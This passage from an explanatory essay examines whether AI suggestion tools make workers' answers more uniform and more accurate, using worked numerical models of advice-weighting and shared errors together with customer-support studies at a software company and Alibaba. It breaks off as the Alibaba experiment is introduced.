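# Do AI suggestions make workers more alike and less prone to error?

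## What a suggestion tool does and what it means for workers to become more alike

A suggestion tool is software that shows a worker a proposed answer or action and leaves the decision to the worker. Suppose a customer writes to a software company's help desk, "I can't log in." One support worker, Marta, would ask whether caps lock is on. Her colleague Joel would send a password reset link. Now suppose both use a suggestion tool that shows the caps lock question beside the chat. If both send it, the customer gets the same reply whichever of them picks up the chat.

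Support desks, hospitals, recruiters and courts have all adopted these tools. Employers usually hope the tools will lead staff to handle the same case in the same way and to make fewer mistakes. Greater consistency doesn't necessarily reduce mistakes, though people often talk as though it does. If the tool tells both Marta and Joel to check caps lock when the problem lies elsewhere, they handle the case the same way but each waste five minutes.

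### From the customer's message to the worker's reply

Marta and Joel are invented, but the login problem and the caps lock reply come from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 support workers at a large business software company. The company introduced its tool mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the software is old by current standards, but the basic arrangement is still common.

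The tool bases its suggestions on the whole conversation so far. For example, a customer may be unable to track employees' hours during business trips. If the customer has already mentioned owning the premium version of the product, the feature should work, and the worker needs to find the fault. If the customer owns the standard version, the worker should recommend an upgrade. Two workers with the same tool therefore see the same suggestion only when their conversations have been similar up to that point. A worker who never asks about the version may get a different suggestion from a colleague who did. Radiologists who read the same scan with the same software come closer to seeing the same suggestion.

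The tool's suggestions draw on several sources. The vendor started from a general language model, which had learned the patterns of written language by predicting the next word in very large amounts of text. It then trained the model further on past customer chats, labelled by whether the worker had solved the problem and how long that took, and flagged the chats of workers the company counted as top performers. Another round of training favoured replies that showed empathy or offered suitable technical documentation. The tool could also give the worker a link to the company's internal documents.

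Some simpler tools suggest existing text instead of writing new text. *COTA* (Molino, Zheng and Wang, 2018) describes one such system at Uber, where support staff already chose their answers from thousands of reply templates. After training on about 2.8 million past tickets, the system ranked those templates for each new ticket. Its first choice matched the template on record about 55% of the time, and its top three included that template about 75% of the time.

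How workers become more alike depends on where the suggestions come from. A tool that predicts which template staff have usually picked will pull everyone towards the desk's usual habits, including bad ones. If the training data flags the top performers, the tool will pull everyone towards their habits instead, which is presumably better. Labels for solved and unsolved cases add some check on whether an answer worked. With any of these methods, a suggestion can still be wrong for a particular case.

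What the worker sees also varies. The tool in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' example shows two possible replies, and it shows nothing where it has too little training data. Uber's tool showed three templates. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a tool at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that offers one line of diagnosis (for example, that the customer is asking about an exchange) and one line proposing what to do about it. The customer sees none of this. The Alibaba worker can copy the suggestion into the chat box and edit it, ignore it and write something else, or send it with one click, which plainly takes the least effort.

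Researchers call the share of suggestions that workers follow *adherence*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a suggestion as followed when the worker copies it or types something very similar. Average adherence was 38%, and the middle half of workers' monthly figures ranged from 23% to 50%. Ni and colleagues count chats instead of suggestions. On an average day, a worker with access used a suggestion in about 29% of chats, sending it unchanged in 22% and editing it in 7%. Among those with access, 18% never used the tool, while 6% used it in every chat.

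The 38% and the 29% have different denominators, so they don't show that the first group trusted its tool more. Adherence also doesn't measure influence, because a worker who would have typed "Happy to help" anyway counts as having followed the suggestion. Low adherence isn't in itself a sign of failure, since some suggestions are wrong or irrelevant and workers should ignore them.

### Three outcomes that can come apart

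*Performance convergence* means that the gap between the best and worst workers narrows on some measured outcome, such as problems solved per hour. *Behavioural convergence* means that workers choose, say or write more similar things, whether or not the results improve. *Error reduction* means fewer wrong answers. Studies of suggestion tools report all three, and confusing them leads to conclusions that the data do not support.

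An invented example shows how each can happen alone. Marta and Joel each answer the same ten tickets before and after their employer installs a tool.

| What changes | Correct answers before (Marta, Joel) | Correct answers after (Marta, Joel) | Tickets with the same answer, before and after | Total errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only behaviour converges | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 4, then 10 | 6, then 6 |
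| Only performance converges | 9, 5 | 8, 6 | 4, then 4 | 6, then 6 |
| Only errors fall | 6, 6 | 8, 8 | 10, then 10 | 8, then 4 |

In the first row, the two workers used to get different tickets wrong. Now they send identical replies to all ten and get the same three wrong. A manager could most easily misread the second row, where the gap between the workers has halved, but Joel's improvement is offset by Marta's decline, so customers as a group are no better off. In the third row, both workers were already sending identical, out-of-date replies, and the tool corrected two of them without making the workers any more alike.

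Measuring similarity takes some care. In medicine the usual term is inter-reader agreement, meaning how often clinicians who judge the same case reach the same answer, and the usual statistic is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula for two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

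Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 scans and each calls 80 clear and 20 suspicious. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on about 68 scans (64 that both call clear and 4 that both call suspicious). If they agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which means they achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa values between 0.41 and 0.60 are commonly labeled "moderate", although *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, which uses these labels, describes them as arbitrary.

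Kappa's correction for chance agreement can be large when nearly all the answers fall into one category. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters agreed 97% of the time on one item, but kappa for that item was 0.027, barely above chance. The percentage of agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how lopsided the answers were. Kappa also doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so two radiologists who miss the same tumours can score a perfect 1.

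### Why firms want workers to agree

Much of the case for uniformity rests on a study of an insurance company described in *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2023; first published in 2021), which calls it a "noise audit". The company employed underwriters, who set the premium for a risk such as fraud at a bank, and claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. Each new case went to whoever was free. For the study, executives wrote realistic descriptions of five cases for each group. Each employee judged two or three of them alone, without knowing that the purpose was to measure how much their answers varied.

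In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman says that 50 people read a case and explains how their disagreement was measured. The measure is the difference between the premiums set by two randomly chosen underwriters, divided by the average of the two. Most of the company's executives expected a result of 10% or less, and 10% was also the median guess of 828 senior managers from various industries. A 10% difference would mean, for example, that one underwriter quoted $9,500 and another $10,500.

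The median difference between pairs of underwriters was 55%, which is the gap between quotes of $9,500 and about $16,700. For claims adjusters it was 43%. An asset management firm later ran a similar exercise, in which 42 experienced investors valued the same share from the same one-page description. Their median difference was 41%.

Quotes that are too high do not cancel out quotes that are too low, because they go to different customers. A company that charges one client too much may lose the business, and if it charges the next client too little, it takes on a risk at a loss. One of the insurer's executives estimated the annual cost in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the audit did not measure it. *Noise*, an article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues that shares its title with the book, describes how a financial firm lost business because its quotes varied. A longtime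 customer accidentally sent the same application to two of the firm's offices, received two very different quotes and went to a competitor.

The audit does not justify uniformity everywhere. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, an interview with Nesterak, Kahneman explains that the concern is with organisations that want to speak with one voice. Nobody wants all film critics to agree, and a firm that gives several teams the same problem hopes they will try different things.

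### Bias, and the several kinds of noise

The audit also could not show which underwriter was right, because nobody knew the correct premium. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a shooting range. If a team shares a rifle with a bent sight, its shots land close together but away from the bullseye. This consistent error in one direction is bias. If the shots scatter widely around the bullseye, the error is noise. Someone who sees only the back of the target, without the bullseye, can measure the scatter but cannot tell whether a tight cluster is in the right place. Similarly, the insurance audit could measure how much underwriters disagreed but not how accurate they were, and a study of a suggestion tool has the same limit if it reports only how alike the workers have become.

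strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) gives the book's names for three sources of noise. Level noise is a steady difference between workers, such as when Marta grants larger refunds than Joel. Occasion noise is one worker's inconsistency from day to day, such as when Joel refuses a refund on Monday that he would allow on Friday. When software developers estimated the time for the same task on two different days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. Pattern noise is a worker's personal reaction to particular cases. Marta might be generous overall but strict with late deliveries.

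Between-worker variance, the statistical term for how much different workers' answers to the same case differ, usually combines all of these. If an underwriter prices a case only once, we can't tell how much of the gap with a colleague's price came from a settled temperament and how much from that morning's mood.

A shared suggestion can reduce every kind of noise at once, because it is the same for Marta and Joel, and on Monday and Friday. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony makes this argument for algorithms that replace human judgment, because their output stays the same as long as the algorithm does. The argument holds best for software that ranks fixed templates, since a language model can word its answer differently each time. Sibony also warns that an algorithm trained on biased human judgments may introduce a systematic error, in which case everyone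 who uses it makes the same mistakes. Workers follow only some of a tool's suggestions, so both the benefit and the danger are smaller than with an algorithm that replaces their judgment.

### Scripts, checklists and guidelines came first

Firms and professions standardised judgment long before they had language models. Kahneman's favourite example is the Apgar score, a short rule for assessing newborns' health, which he believes almost completely removes noise among physicians. Call centres have scripts, and Uber had its templates.

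Sentencing guidelines in American federal courts were mandatory until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. While they were mandatory, a defendant who drew a relatively harsh judge received a sentence 2.8 months longer than an average judge would have given. The legal scholar Crystal Yang, whose study of almost 400,000 sentences Kahneman and colleagues describe, found that this difference doubled after the change. Most judges (75%) preferred advisory guidelines, and only 3% preferred mandatory ones. A suggestion tool is also advisory, so there is no reason to expect it to make workers as uniform as a binding rule would.

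This history also affects how to read the experiments, because the companies already gave workers standard answers or other guidance. At Alibaba, workers without the AI tool could still search a library of standard replies and procedures by keyword. Uber's comparison group kept its templates and lost only the ranking. Handling time fell by about 10% among the workers who saw the suggestions because they found the existing standard answers faster. The software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had internal documentation and weekly coaching from managers.

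Most such studies compare AI suggestions with older standard answers, and hardly any compare them with workers who have no help. If a tool makes Alibaba's workers only slightly more alike, that may be because the reply library had already made them much more alike years earlier.

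## How one shared suggestion changes disagreement, error and shared mistakes

When every worker sees the same suggestion, their answers move closer together, and any mistake in the suggestion spreads to all of them. Two small models show how these effects trade off, one for numerical answers, such as a price or a delivery time, and one for answers that are either right or wrong. The figures are illustrative, but the formulas come from standard work on forecasting and advice.

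### When the answer is a number

Suppose Marta and Joel each estimate how long a repair visit will take, and the true figure is 60 minutes. Marta guesses 72, Joel guesses 52, and their tool suggests 66. If each settles halfway between their own guess and the tool's, Marta ends at 69 and Joel at 59. They now differ by 10 minutes instead of 20, and each is closer to the true figure. But the average of their two estimates has moved further from it, from 62 to 64.

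The general version needs a few symbols. Write T for the true answer. Worker i's own estimate is T + eᵢ, where eᵢ is that worker's error. These errors average zero, have a standard deviation of 10 minutes and are independent of one another. The tool's estimate is T + t, where t also averages zero but has a standard deviation of 6. Everyone who works on the same case gets the same t. The weight w runs from 0 (the worker ignores the tool) to 1 (the worker copies it). The final answer is then

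y = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × tool's estimate = T + (1 − w)eᵢ + wt

The part (1 − w)eᵢ differs from worker to worker, while wt is the same for all of them. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so multiplying an error by some factor multiplies its variance by the square of that factor:

between-worker variance = (1 − w)² × 100

shared error variance = w² × 36

The individual mean squared error, the average squared distance between one worker's answer and the truth, is the sum of the between-worker part and the shared part. If the firm averages the answers of 25 workers, the between-worker part shrinks to a twenty-fifth because their personal errors largely cancel, but the shared part stays the same.

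| Weight on the tool (w) | Between-worker variance | Shared error variance | Individual error | Error of the average of 25 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 9 | 34 | 10 |
| 0.735 | 7 | 19.5 | 26.5 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

The square roots of these figures give the typical error in minutes, which is 10 for a worker alone, about 5 for a worker who uses the best weight, and 6 for a worker who copies the tool.

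The best weight for the suggestion is the worker's error variance divided by the sum of the worker's and the suggestion's error variances, here 100/136, or 0.735. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive the same rule for people taking advice from another person in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. If the adviser's error variance is a third of the person's own, the advice should get a weight of 75%.

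As w rises above 0.735, workers keep agreeing more, but their answers get worse. At w = 1 they agree perfectly, yet they are less accurate than at w = 0.5, where Marta and Joel would still typically differ by about 7 minutes. A manager who tracked only consistency would push everyone to copy the tool and consider the result a success.

The last column of the table shows that the average of 25 workers is less accurate at w = 0.735 than at w = 0, with a typical miss of more than 4 minutes instead of 2, even though every worker is more accurate. Twenty-five independent guesses together contain more information than the tool does, and relying heavily on the tool loses much of it. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) recounts the classic demonstration of how accurate the average of such guesses can be. At an ox-weighing competition that Francis Galton visited in 1906, the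 average of 787 guesses came very close to the animal's weight.

*Metawisdom of the Crowd* (Atwell and Twyman, 2023) describes the trade-off as a race between individual accuracy and diversity. It uses the diversity prediction theorem, an identity in which a group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the answers around the group's average. This identity confirms the table. At w = 0.5, the average individual squared error is 34 and the spread is 24 (slightly below 25 because the group's average is calculated from the 25 answers), so the group's squared error is 10.

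How much the suggestion harms the average depends on the size of the group and on the weight. For three workers, moving from w = 0 to w = 0.5 cuts the error of the average from 33 to 17. The same move makes the average worse only with nine or more workers. Even a group of 25 gains a little if w stays below 0.2. If nobody combines the answers, as with insurance quotes that go to different customers, the last column hardly matters. It matters more for hiring panels, committees of doctors and teams of forecasters, which do combine answers.

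### Leaning too little, or unevenly

Experiments on advice suggest realistic values for w. Researchers ask someone for an estimate, show them an adviser's figure and let them revise. They then divide the distance the person moved by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good.

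If workers in the repair example gave the suggestion a weight of 0.37, their individual error would be about 45, and they would get most of the available benefit. But even with this fairly little weight on the suggestion, the error of the 25-worker average would be 6.5, compared with 4 without the tool.

Workers may misjudge how good they are, and the effect on their error depends on whether they blend their own estimate with the tool's or pick one of the two. Suppose a worker overrates their own accuracy relative to the tool's by a factor of three. Under Bednarik and Schultze's formula, a worker who blends the estimates puts a weight of 0.48 on the tool and ends with an error of about 35. A worker who picks whichever source seems better chooses their own estimate and keeps an error of 100. In four experiments that Bednarik and Schultze describe, people chose one estimate outright in close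 to half the cases.

An average weight can therefore mislead. As *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* explains, a mean of 0.3 may look like steady blending when people are using a mixture of strategies. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give a formula for the error that varying weights add. If the weight w varies independently of the two errors, the expected squared error rises by the variance of w times the variance of the gap between the two estimates, which is 136 in the repair example.

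The same average reliance on suggestions can produce quite different amounts of convergence and improvement, depending on whether workers move partway towards every suggestion or copy some and ignore the rest. Average adherence was 38% at the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. If workers in the repair example moved 38% of the way towards every suggestion, their error would be about 44 and the between-worker variance about 38. If they instead copied 38% of the suggestions outright and ignored the rest, their error would be about 76 and the variance about 70.

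The measured weight people give to advice also depends on how it is averaged. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a weight of 0.65 on advice from a company's AI when all forecasts are pooled, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the person's first guess. The weight is 0.38 when it is averaged within each participant and then across participants, after dropping the smallest gaps between advice and first guess and capping extreme values.

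### When worker and tool make the same mistakes

The two errors in the table are assumed to be independent, which is optimistic for a tool that learned from the workers' own past answers. Wang and colleagues similarly note that combining forecasts works best when they fall on opposite sides of the truth, which rarely happens when they are based on similar data and methods.

Claeskens and colleagues give the general formula for two forecasts. In the repair example, it adds 2w(1 − w) × ρ × 10 × 6 to the individual error, where ρ is the correlation between the worker's error and the tool's. With ρ = 0.3, the error at w = 0.5 is 43 instead of 34, and the best weight lowers it only to about 33. If ρ reaches 0.6, the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, copying the tool is best because the worker's own guess adds nothing useful.

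Overlap also makes the 25-worker average less accurate before anyone looks at a suggestion. If ρ = 0.3 and the workers' errors have nothing else in common, the average starts with an error of about 13 instead of 4. At w = 0.5, the error rises to about 21. The tool still makes the average worse, but by less, because the workers' errors were less independent to begin with.

Another assumption of the model is that the tool is right on average. If the tool consistently overestimates by 5 minutes, it adds w² × 25 to both the individual error and the error of the average, no matter how many workers the firm consults. The bias acts like the bent sight in Kahneman and colleagues' shooting-range example, except that each worker can decide how far to follow the tool. With this bias, the best weight to give the tool's suggestion falls from 0.735 to about 0.62.

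### When the answer is right or wrong

Workers can't average their answers when the choice is between options such as resetting a password and asking about caps lock. For these choices, let p be the worker's accuracy alone and q the tool's accuracy. Let r be how often a worker who would have been wrong takes a correct suggestion, and m how often a worker who would have been right takes a wrong one. Studies of AI advice often report r as "relative AI-reliance" and 1 − m as "relative self-reliance", the terms used in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

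A suggestion rescues an answer when the worker is wrong, the tool is right and the worker switches. It spoils an answer when the worker is right, the tool is wrong and the worker switches. If worker and tool err independently,

change in accuracy = q(1 − p)r − (1 − q)pm

Suppose q = 0.85, r = 0.6 and m = 0.4, and Joel is right 70% of the time on his own. Out of 1,000 tickets, he would get 300 wrong without the tool. The tool is right on 255 of those, and he accepts its suggestion on 153. The tool is wrong on 105 of the 700 he would have got right, and he accepts the wrong suggestion on 42. He now gets 700 + 153 − 42 = 811 tickets right, so his accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.811.

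Marta, who is right 95% of the time, makes only 50 mistakes. The tool corrects about 25 of them but turns 57 of her correct answers into wrong ones, so her accuracy falls to about 0.919. The gap between the two narrows from 25 percentage points to about 11, and their combined errors fall, but Marta's customers are worse off. Customer-support data can show whether real top performers become less accurate in this way.

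The suggestion helps when the rescues outnumber the spoiled answers, that is, when

p/(1 − p) < q/(1 − q) × r/m

Each fraction with p or q is the odds of being right. The tool's odds are about 5.7 to 1. Multiplying by r/m, which is 1.5, gives 8.5 to 1, or an accuracy of about 0.895. Any worker less accurate than that gains. Even a worker at 0.88, who is more accurate than the tool, gains because workers in this example take right suggestions more readily than wrong ones. If r and m both equal some rate f, the change simplifies to f(q − p), and the tool helps only workers who are less accurate than it is.

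Who follows the tool therefore matters as much as how many do. Marta and Joel average 0.825 without it and 0.865 if both use it. If only Joel uses it, they average about 0.88, and if only Marta does, about 0.81. The last case is worse than using no tool, and a manager could produce it by giving a new tool to the best staff first.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested an equivalent formula against data in *Beyond AI advice*. They compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person settles any disagreement. Their models of the two methods correctly predicted which would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons.

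They also measured the two rates across ten datasets, covering tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it 34% of the time, so r was 0.34. People who were right when the advice was wrong kept their answer 80% of the time, so m was 0.20. Both rates are well below those in Joel's example. The AI was right in 77% of cases. With those figures, Joel's accuracy would rise only to about 0.75, and the break-even point would be about 0.85.

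### Telling good suggestions from bad

An employer can raise r by persuading workers to trust the tool more, but that may also raise m. If a redesign raises r from 0.6 to 0.8 and m from 0.4 to 0.6, Joel's accuracy rises further, to 0.841, while Marta's falls to about 0.90.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which showing people more of an AI's workings made its advice more persuasive without helping them spot its errors. The 240 participants judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some also saw the AI's separate conclusion from each source. When the two conclusions matched, these participants followed the advice more, although the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether the conclusions matched or not.

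Checking a suggestion also takes time, which neither model includes. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) gives a hypothetical example of a worker who is right 60% of the time and an aid that is right 70% of the time. The worker accepts half the suggestions at random. After rejecting one, the worker has less time to solve the problem and is right only 40% of the time. Accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 55%, which is worse than either ignoring the aid or always accepting its suggestions. If the worker instead accepts 70% of good suggestions and 30% of bad ones, accuracy rises to 66%, which is better than working alone but still worse than always accepting the suggestions.

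Some ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones is therefore useful, but the benefit may not justify the time it takes. The result in the example depends heavily on how long it takes to reject a suggestion. A support worker can dismiss an irrelevant reply in a second, but a doctor may need much longer to rule out a suggested diagnosis.

Shared mistakes also matter, though less than one might expect. If worker and tool are wrong together more often than independence implies, the tool can correct fewer of the worker's mistakes, but it can also spoil fewer correct answers. With p and q unchanged, each extra percentage point of cases that both get wrong lowers the worker's accuracy by r − m percentage points, or 0.2 in the example. If Joel and the tool were both wrong on 10% of tickets instead of 4.5%, his accuracy would be 0.80 instead of 0.811. Overlap does no harm to a worker who can't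 tell good suggestions from bad, because r equals m and the two effects cancel.

### What agreement is worth after everyone has seen the suggestion

Employers often treat agreement among workers as a sign that an answer is right. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), agreement among independent people points towards the correct answer as long as individuals do better than chance, but real decision-makers often aren't independent.

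The right-or-wrong model shows how a shared suggestion changes that signal. We consider questions with two possible answers and give the tool first to a pair of workers like Joel, then to a pair like Marta.

| Each worker's accuracy alone | How often the pair agrees, before and after | How often they are wrong when they agree, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58%, then 75% | 15.5%, then 8.4% |
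| 95% | 90.5%, then 89.3% | 0.3%, then 3.1% |

With the suggestion, the weaker pair agree more often, and when they agree they are more likely to be right. The stronger pair agree slightly less often, because a wrong suggestion sometimes sways one of them and not the other. When they agree, they are wrong about eleven times as often as before. A hospital that asks a second expert to check the first would lose much of the protection that check provides if both had seen the same wrong suggestion.

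The problem from the repair example returns in larger groups. Without the tool, a majority vote among 25 workers like Joel is right about 98% of the time. With it, the majority is right about 88% of the time, even though each worker has improved. The drop comes from the 15% of cases where the tool is wrong. In those cases, a worker like Joel is right only 42% of the time, so the majority is usually wrong, and adding workers makes that more likely. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, find a similar limit in a model of voting software, where shared errors leave a minimum error rate that adding voters cannot remove.

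In a group of three, the same tool raises the majority's accuracy from 78% to 87%. He, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar gain in *Tool and Trainer?*, an experiment in which medical trainees judged whether lumps on 30 lung scans were cancerous. Each experimental group had 84 people, and the AI was right on 25 of the scans. Among trainees who had learned without AI, its help during the task raised individual accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5%. The accuracy of majorities in groups of three rose more, from 70.5% to 82.6%.

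The result is also evidence against assuming that workers' errors are independent before they use AI. Without AI, three-person majorities would have been right 75.6% of the time if the trainees' errors had been unrelated, about five percentage points above the actual figure. With AI, the gap was only about two points. Many of the trainees had probably been misreading the same difficult scans, and the AI's different pattern of mistakes reduced some of that overlap.

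The trainees were also fairly good at resisting bad advice. When the AI was wrong, they still gave the correct answer 67% of the time. The majority vote of a large group can still be right after a wrong suggestion if each worker has a better than even chance of being right, which in the model means that p(1 − m) must exceed one half. The trainees met that condition on average, but the average covers only five scans, and most trainees could still have been misled on one of them.

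## Customer support: what happened to the weakest and the strongest workers

In the previous section's arithmetic, the same suggestion tool made the weaker worker, Joel, more accurate and the stronger worker, Marta, less accurate. Customer support is a good place to look for this pattern in real work because companies record how long each chat takes, how the customer rates it and whether the customer comes back. Two large studies followed thousands of support workers before and after they got a suggestion tool. In both, the weakest workers gained the most and the strongest got slightly worse on some measures of quality. Neither study shows a clear fall in the share of customers who left with their problem unsolved.

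### A staggered rollout at a software company

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had records of about three million chats from September 2019 to June 2021. The customers were small businesses in the United States, most of the workers were in the Philippines, and a typical chat took about 40 minutes. Of the 5,172 workers, 1,636 got the tool during those months.

Practical limits strongly affected when each worker got the tool, though the company did not assign access at random. Workers first had to attend a three-hour online training session, only two people ran these sessions, and the company had bought a limited number of licences. Managers also avoided sending a whole team to training at once so that customers would not have to wait. Workers on the same team therefore started months apart. On an average team, 5% of workers had the tool in October 2020 and about 70% had it in January 2021.

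This let the researchers use difference-in-differences. They measured how each worker's results changed after the worker got the tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among workers who did not have it. They also adjusted for months of experience, because new workers improve even without the tool.

The main measure is the number of problems a worker resolves per hour, which averaged just under two before the tool arrived. The tool raised this by 0.30, or 15%. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter on average, and workers handled about 15% more of them per hour, partly by running several at once.

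Nearly all of the improvement is in speed. The share of chats that workers resolved, 82% at the start, rose by an estimated 1.3 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 3.1. We judge errors by this share because a worker who resolves 15% more problems per hour may still leave the same share of customers without an answer. Satisfaction scores did not change, although customers wrote more politely and asked for a manager about a quarter less often.

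One of the study's checks gives a much more favourable figure. Managers chose who went to training, and they may have picked workers who were doing unusually badly or well. To correct for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date when the first person on a worker's team got access as a stand-in for the worker's own date. With this method, the estimated rise in the share of chats resolved is 7.4 percentage points and statistically significant, which would mean roughly 40% fewer unsolved problems.

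Other checks give much smaller figures. Giving busier workers more weight, which better reflects the average customer's experience, reduces the rise to only 0.3 points. In an August 2020 pilot, the company gave the tool to about half of some 50 workers, chosen at random. Their resolution rate rose by an insignificant 1.7 points relative to that of other workers without it. Some subcontractors also did not record resolutions consistently, so the main estimate uses only 56% of the monthly records. The tool may have reduced errors, but the evidence is weak.

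### Gains at the bottom, small losses at the top

To compare weak and strong workers, the researchers ranked everyone on speed, share of chats resolved and customer satisfaction. They averaged each worker's ranks over three months before the tool arrived and divided the workers into fifths. With the tool, the lowest fifth resolved 0.53 more chats per hour, a 36% increase. The three middle fifths gained between 0.26 and 0.32. The highest fifth gained 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

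The top fifth of workers also resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and received slightly lower satisfaction scores, and both declines were statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the tool learned partly from these workers' own chats, so it had little to teach them. They suggest that it either distracted these workers or led them to send adequate replies instead of writing better ones.

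The adherence records fit the second explanation. Workers at all skill levels followed the tool's suggestions at similar rates, and those rates rose over time, even though the best workers had much less to gain. The third of workers who were most reluctant at first followed fewer than 20% of suggestions in their first month, but just over half by the fifth. Workers with more than a year in the job began at 30%, compared with 37% for those with less than three months, but had caught up five months later.

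Workers who followed more suggestions also improved more. Resolutions per hour rose 10% among the fifth of workers who followed suggestions least and close to 25% among the fifth who followed them most. This doesn't prove that following suggestions caused the difference, because workers choose how often to follow them, and those who benefit most have the most reason to do so.

Experience mattered in much the same way as skill. Workers in their first month gained 0.71 resolutions per hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained almost nothing. Part of the newcomers' gain may be ordinary learning, since this calculation does not adjust for how workers improve with time in the job. Comparing workers with the same experience is more convincing, although the company did not form these groups at random either. Workers who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 resolutions per hour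 after two months, while those who never had it took eight to ten months.

The pattern of time savings also suggests that the tool filled gaps in workers' knowledge. Half of all chats concerned payroll, taxes or account access, which even new workers know how to handle, and the tool made those about 10% shorter. It shortened chats about fairly uncommon problems by 14%, and chats about the rarest problems, for which it had few past examples to learn from, by 11%. Among problems that were equally common overall, it saved more time on those the individual worker had seldom handled.

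However, sorting workers by past performance can make the gap between them appear to close even when their skills haven't changed. Some people land in the lowest fifth because they are weak, and others because they had a run of difficult customers. The unlucky ones will probably do better in the next few months with or without a tool, and those who reached the highest fifth through good luck will probably do worse. This effect is called regression to the mean.

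The researchers checked for regression to the mean by plotting resolutions per hour for the top, middle and bottom thirds of workers. All three lines rose after the tool arrived, whereas regression to the mean alone would have made the top third fall. The check is reassuring but not decisive, because a general improvement could hide some regression. The ranking also used three measures over three months, so it depended less on luck than a ranking based on one measure over one month.

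### More similar messages

The results so far concern performance convergence. To look for behavioural convergence, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two texts score 1 for similarity if they have the same meaning and 0 if their meanings are unrelated. For example, "Can you help me with logging in?" and "Why is my login not working?" score 0.68.

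Without the tool, the average similarity between the chats of workers in the top and bottom fifths by skill stayed steady at 0.55. With the tool, it rose to 0.61. Chats by the same worker in different months scored about 0.67 before the tool arrived, so the rise closed about half the gap to that level. Low-skill workers changed their writing more than high-skill workers did, which suggests that the similarity rose mostly because low-skill workers began to write more like high-skill ones.

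The researchers call this evidence only suggestive. Chats can also become more alike because customers ask about more similar things. In addition, the researchers re-sorted workers without the tool into fifths every month, but kept each worker with the tool in the fifth they were in when they got it. A few months later, some of the workers with the tool in the "lowest fifth" would no longer have been among the weakest, and their chats may have come to resemble those of the top workers for that reason alone.

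Better English may also explain part of the change. The tool raised workers' fluency scores, most of all in the Philippines, and two people who both write idiomatic American English may score as more similar even if they give different advice. The similarity measure also cannot show whether the shared advice was right.

### When the tool went down

The tool occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours, and the researchers used these outages to test whether workers were merely passing on suggestions. If they were, they should have slowed down when the suggestions stopped. On 10 September 2020, for instance, an engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100% that morning.

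Compared with before workers had the tool, chats were 10–15% shorter while it was working and 15–25% shorter during outages. The larger drop during outages is hard to take at face value, because it would mean that workers were faster without the tool than with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the estimates are noisy and that the outages, which were rare and not necessarily random, may have coincided with different kinds of chats.

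When an outage came one month after workers got the AI tool, they were not much faster than before they had it, but when one came after three months, they were clearly faster. They seem to have learned something they could use without the tool.

Only some workers kept the gain when the tool was down. The third who followed its suggestions most closely in their first month quickly became faster, even during outages. The third who followed them least did not improve during outages, however long they had had the tool. The researchers' explanation is that workers who never send the tool's replies never find out how customers react to them. The workers who followed the suggestions most closely may also have been quicker learners to begin with.

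The outage test measures only how long chats took. The company recorded resolutions by month, so the researchers could not tell whether the faster workers were still solving customers' problems. Workers who had signed in before an outage also sometimes kept their suggestions, so some of the chats counted as unassisted may have had help.

### A randomised experiment at Alibaba

Ni and colleagues had a stronger design because Alibaba chose at random who got the tool. Of the 5,940 workers, all in the job for less than a year, 2,895 had the tool for four weeks in January and February 2024, and the other 3,045 did not. The researchers also had data from the four weeks before. The work was different too, with chats lasting about eight minutes and workers typically handling two or three at once.

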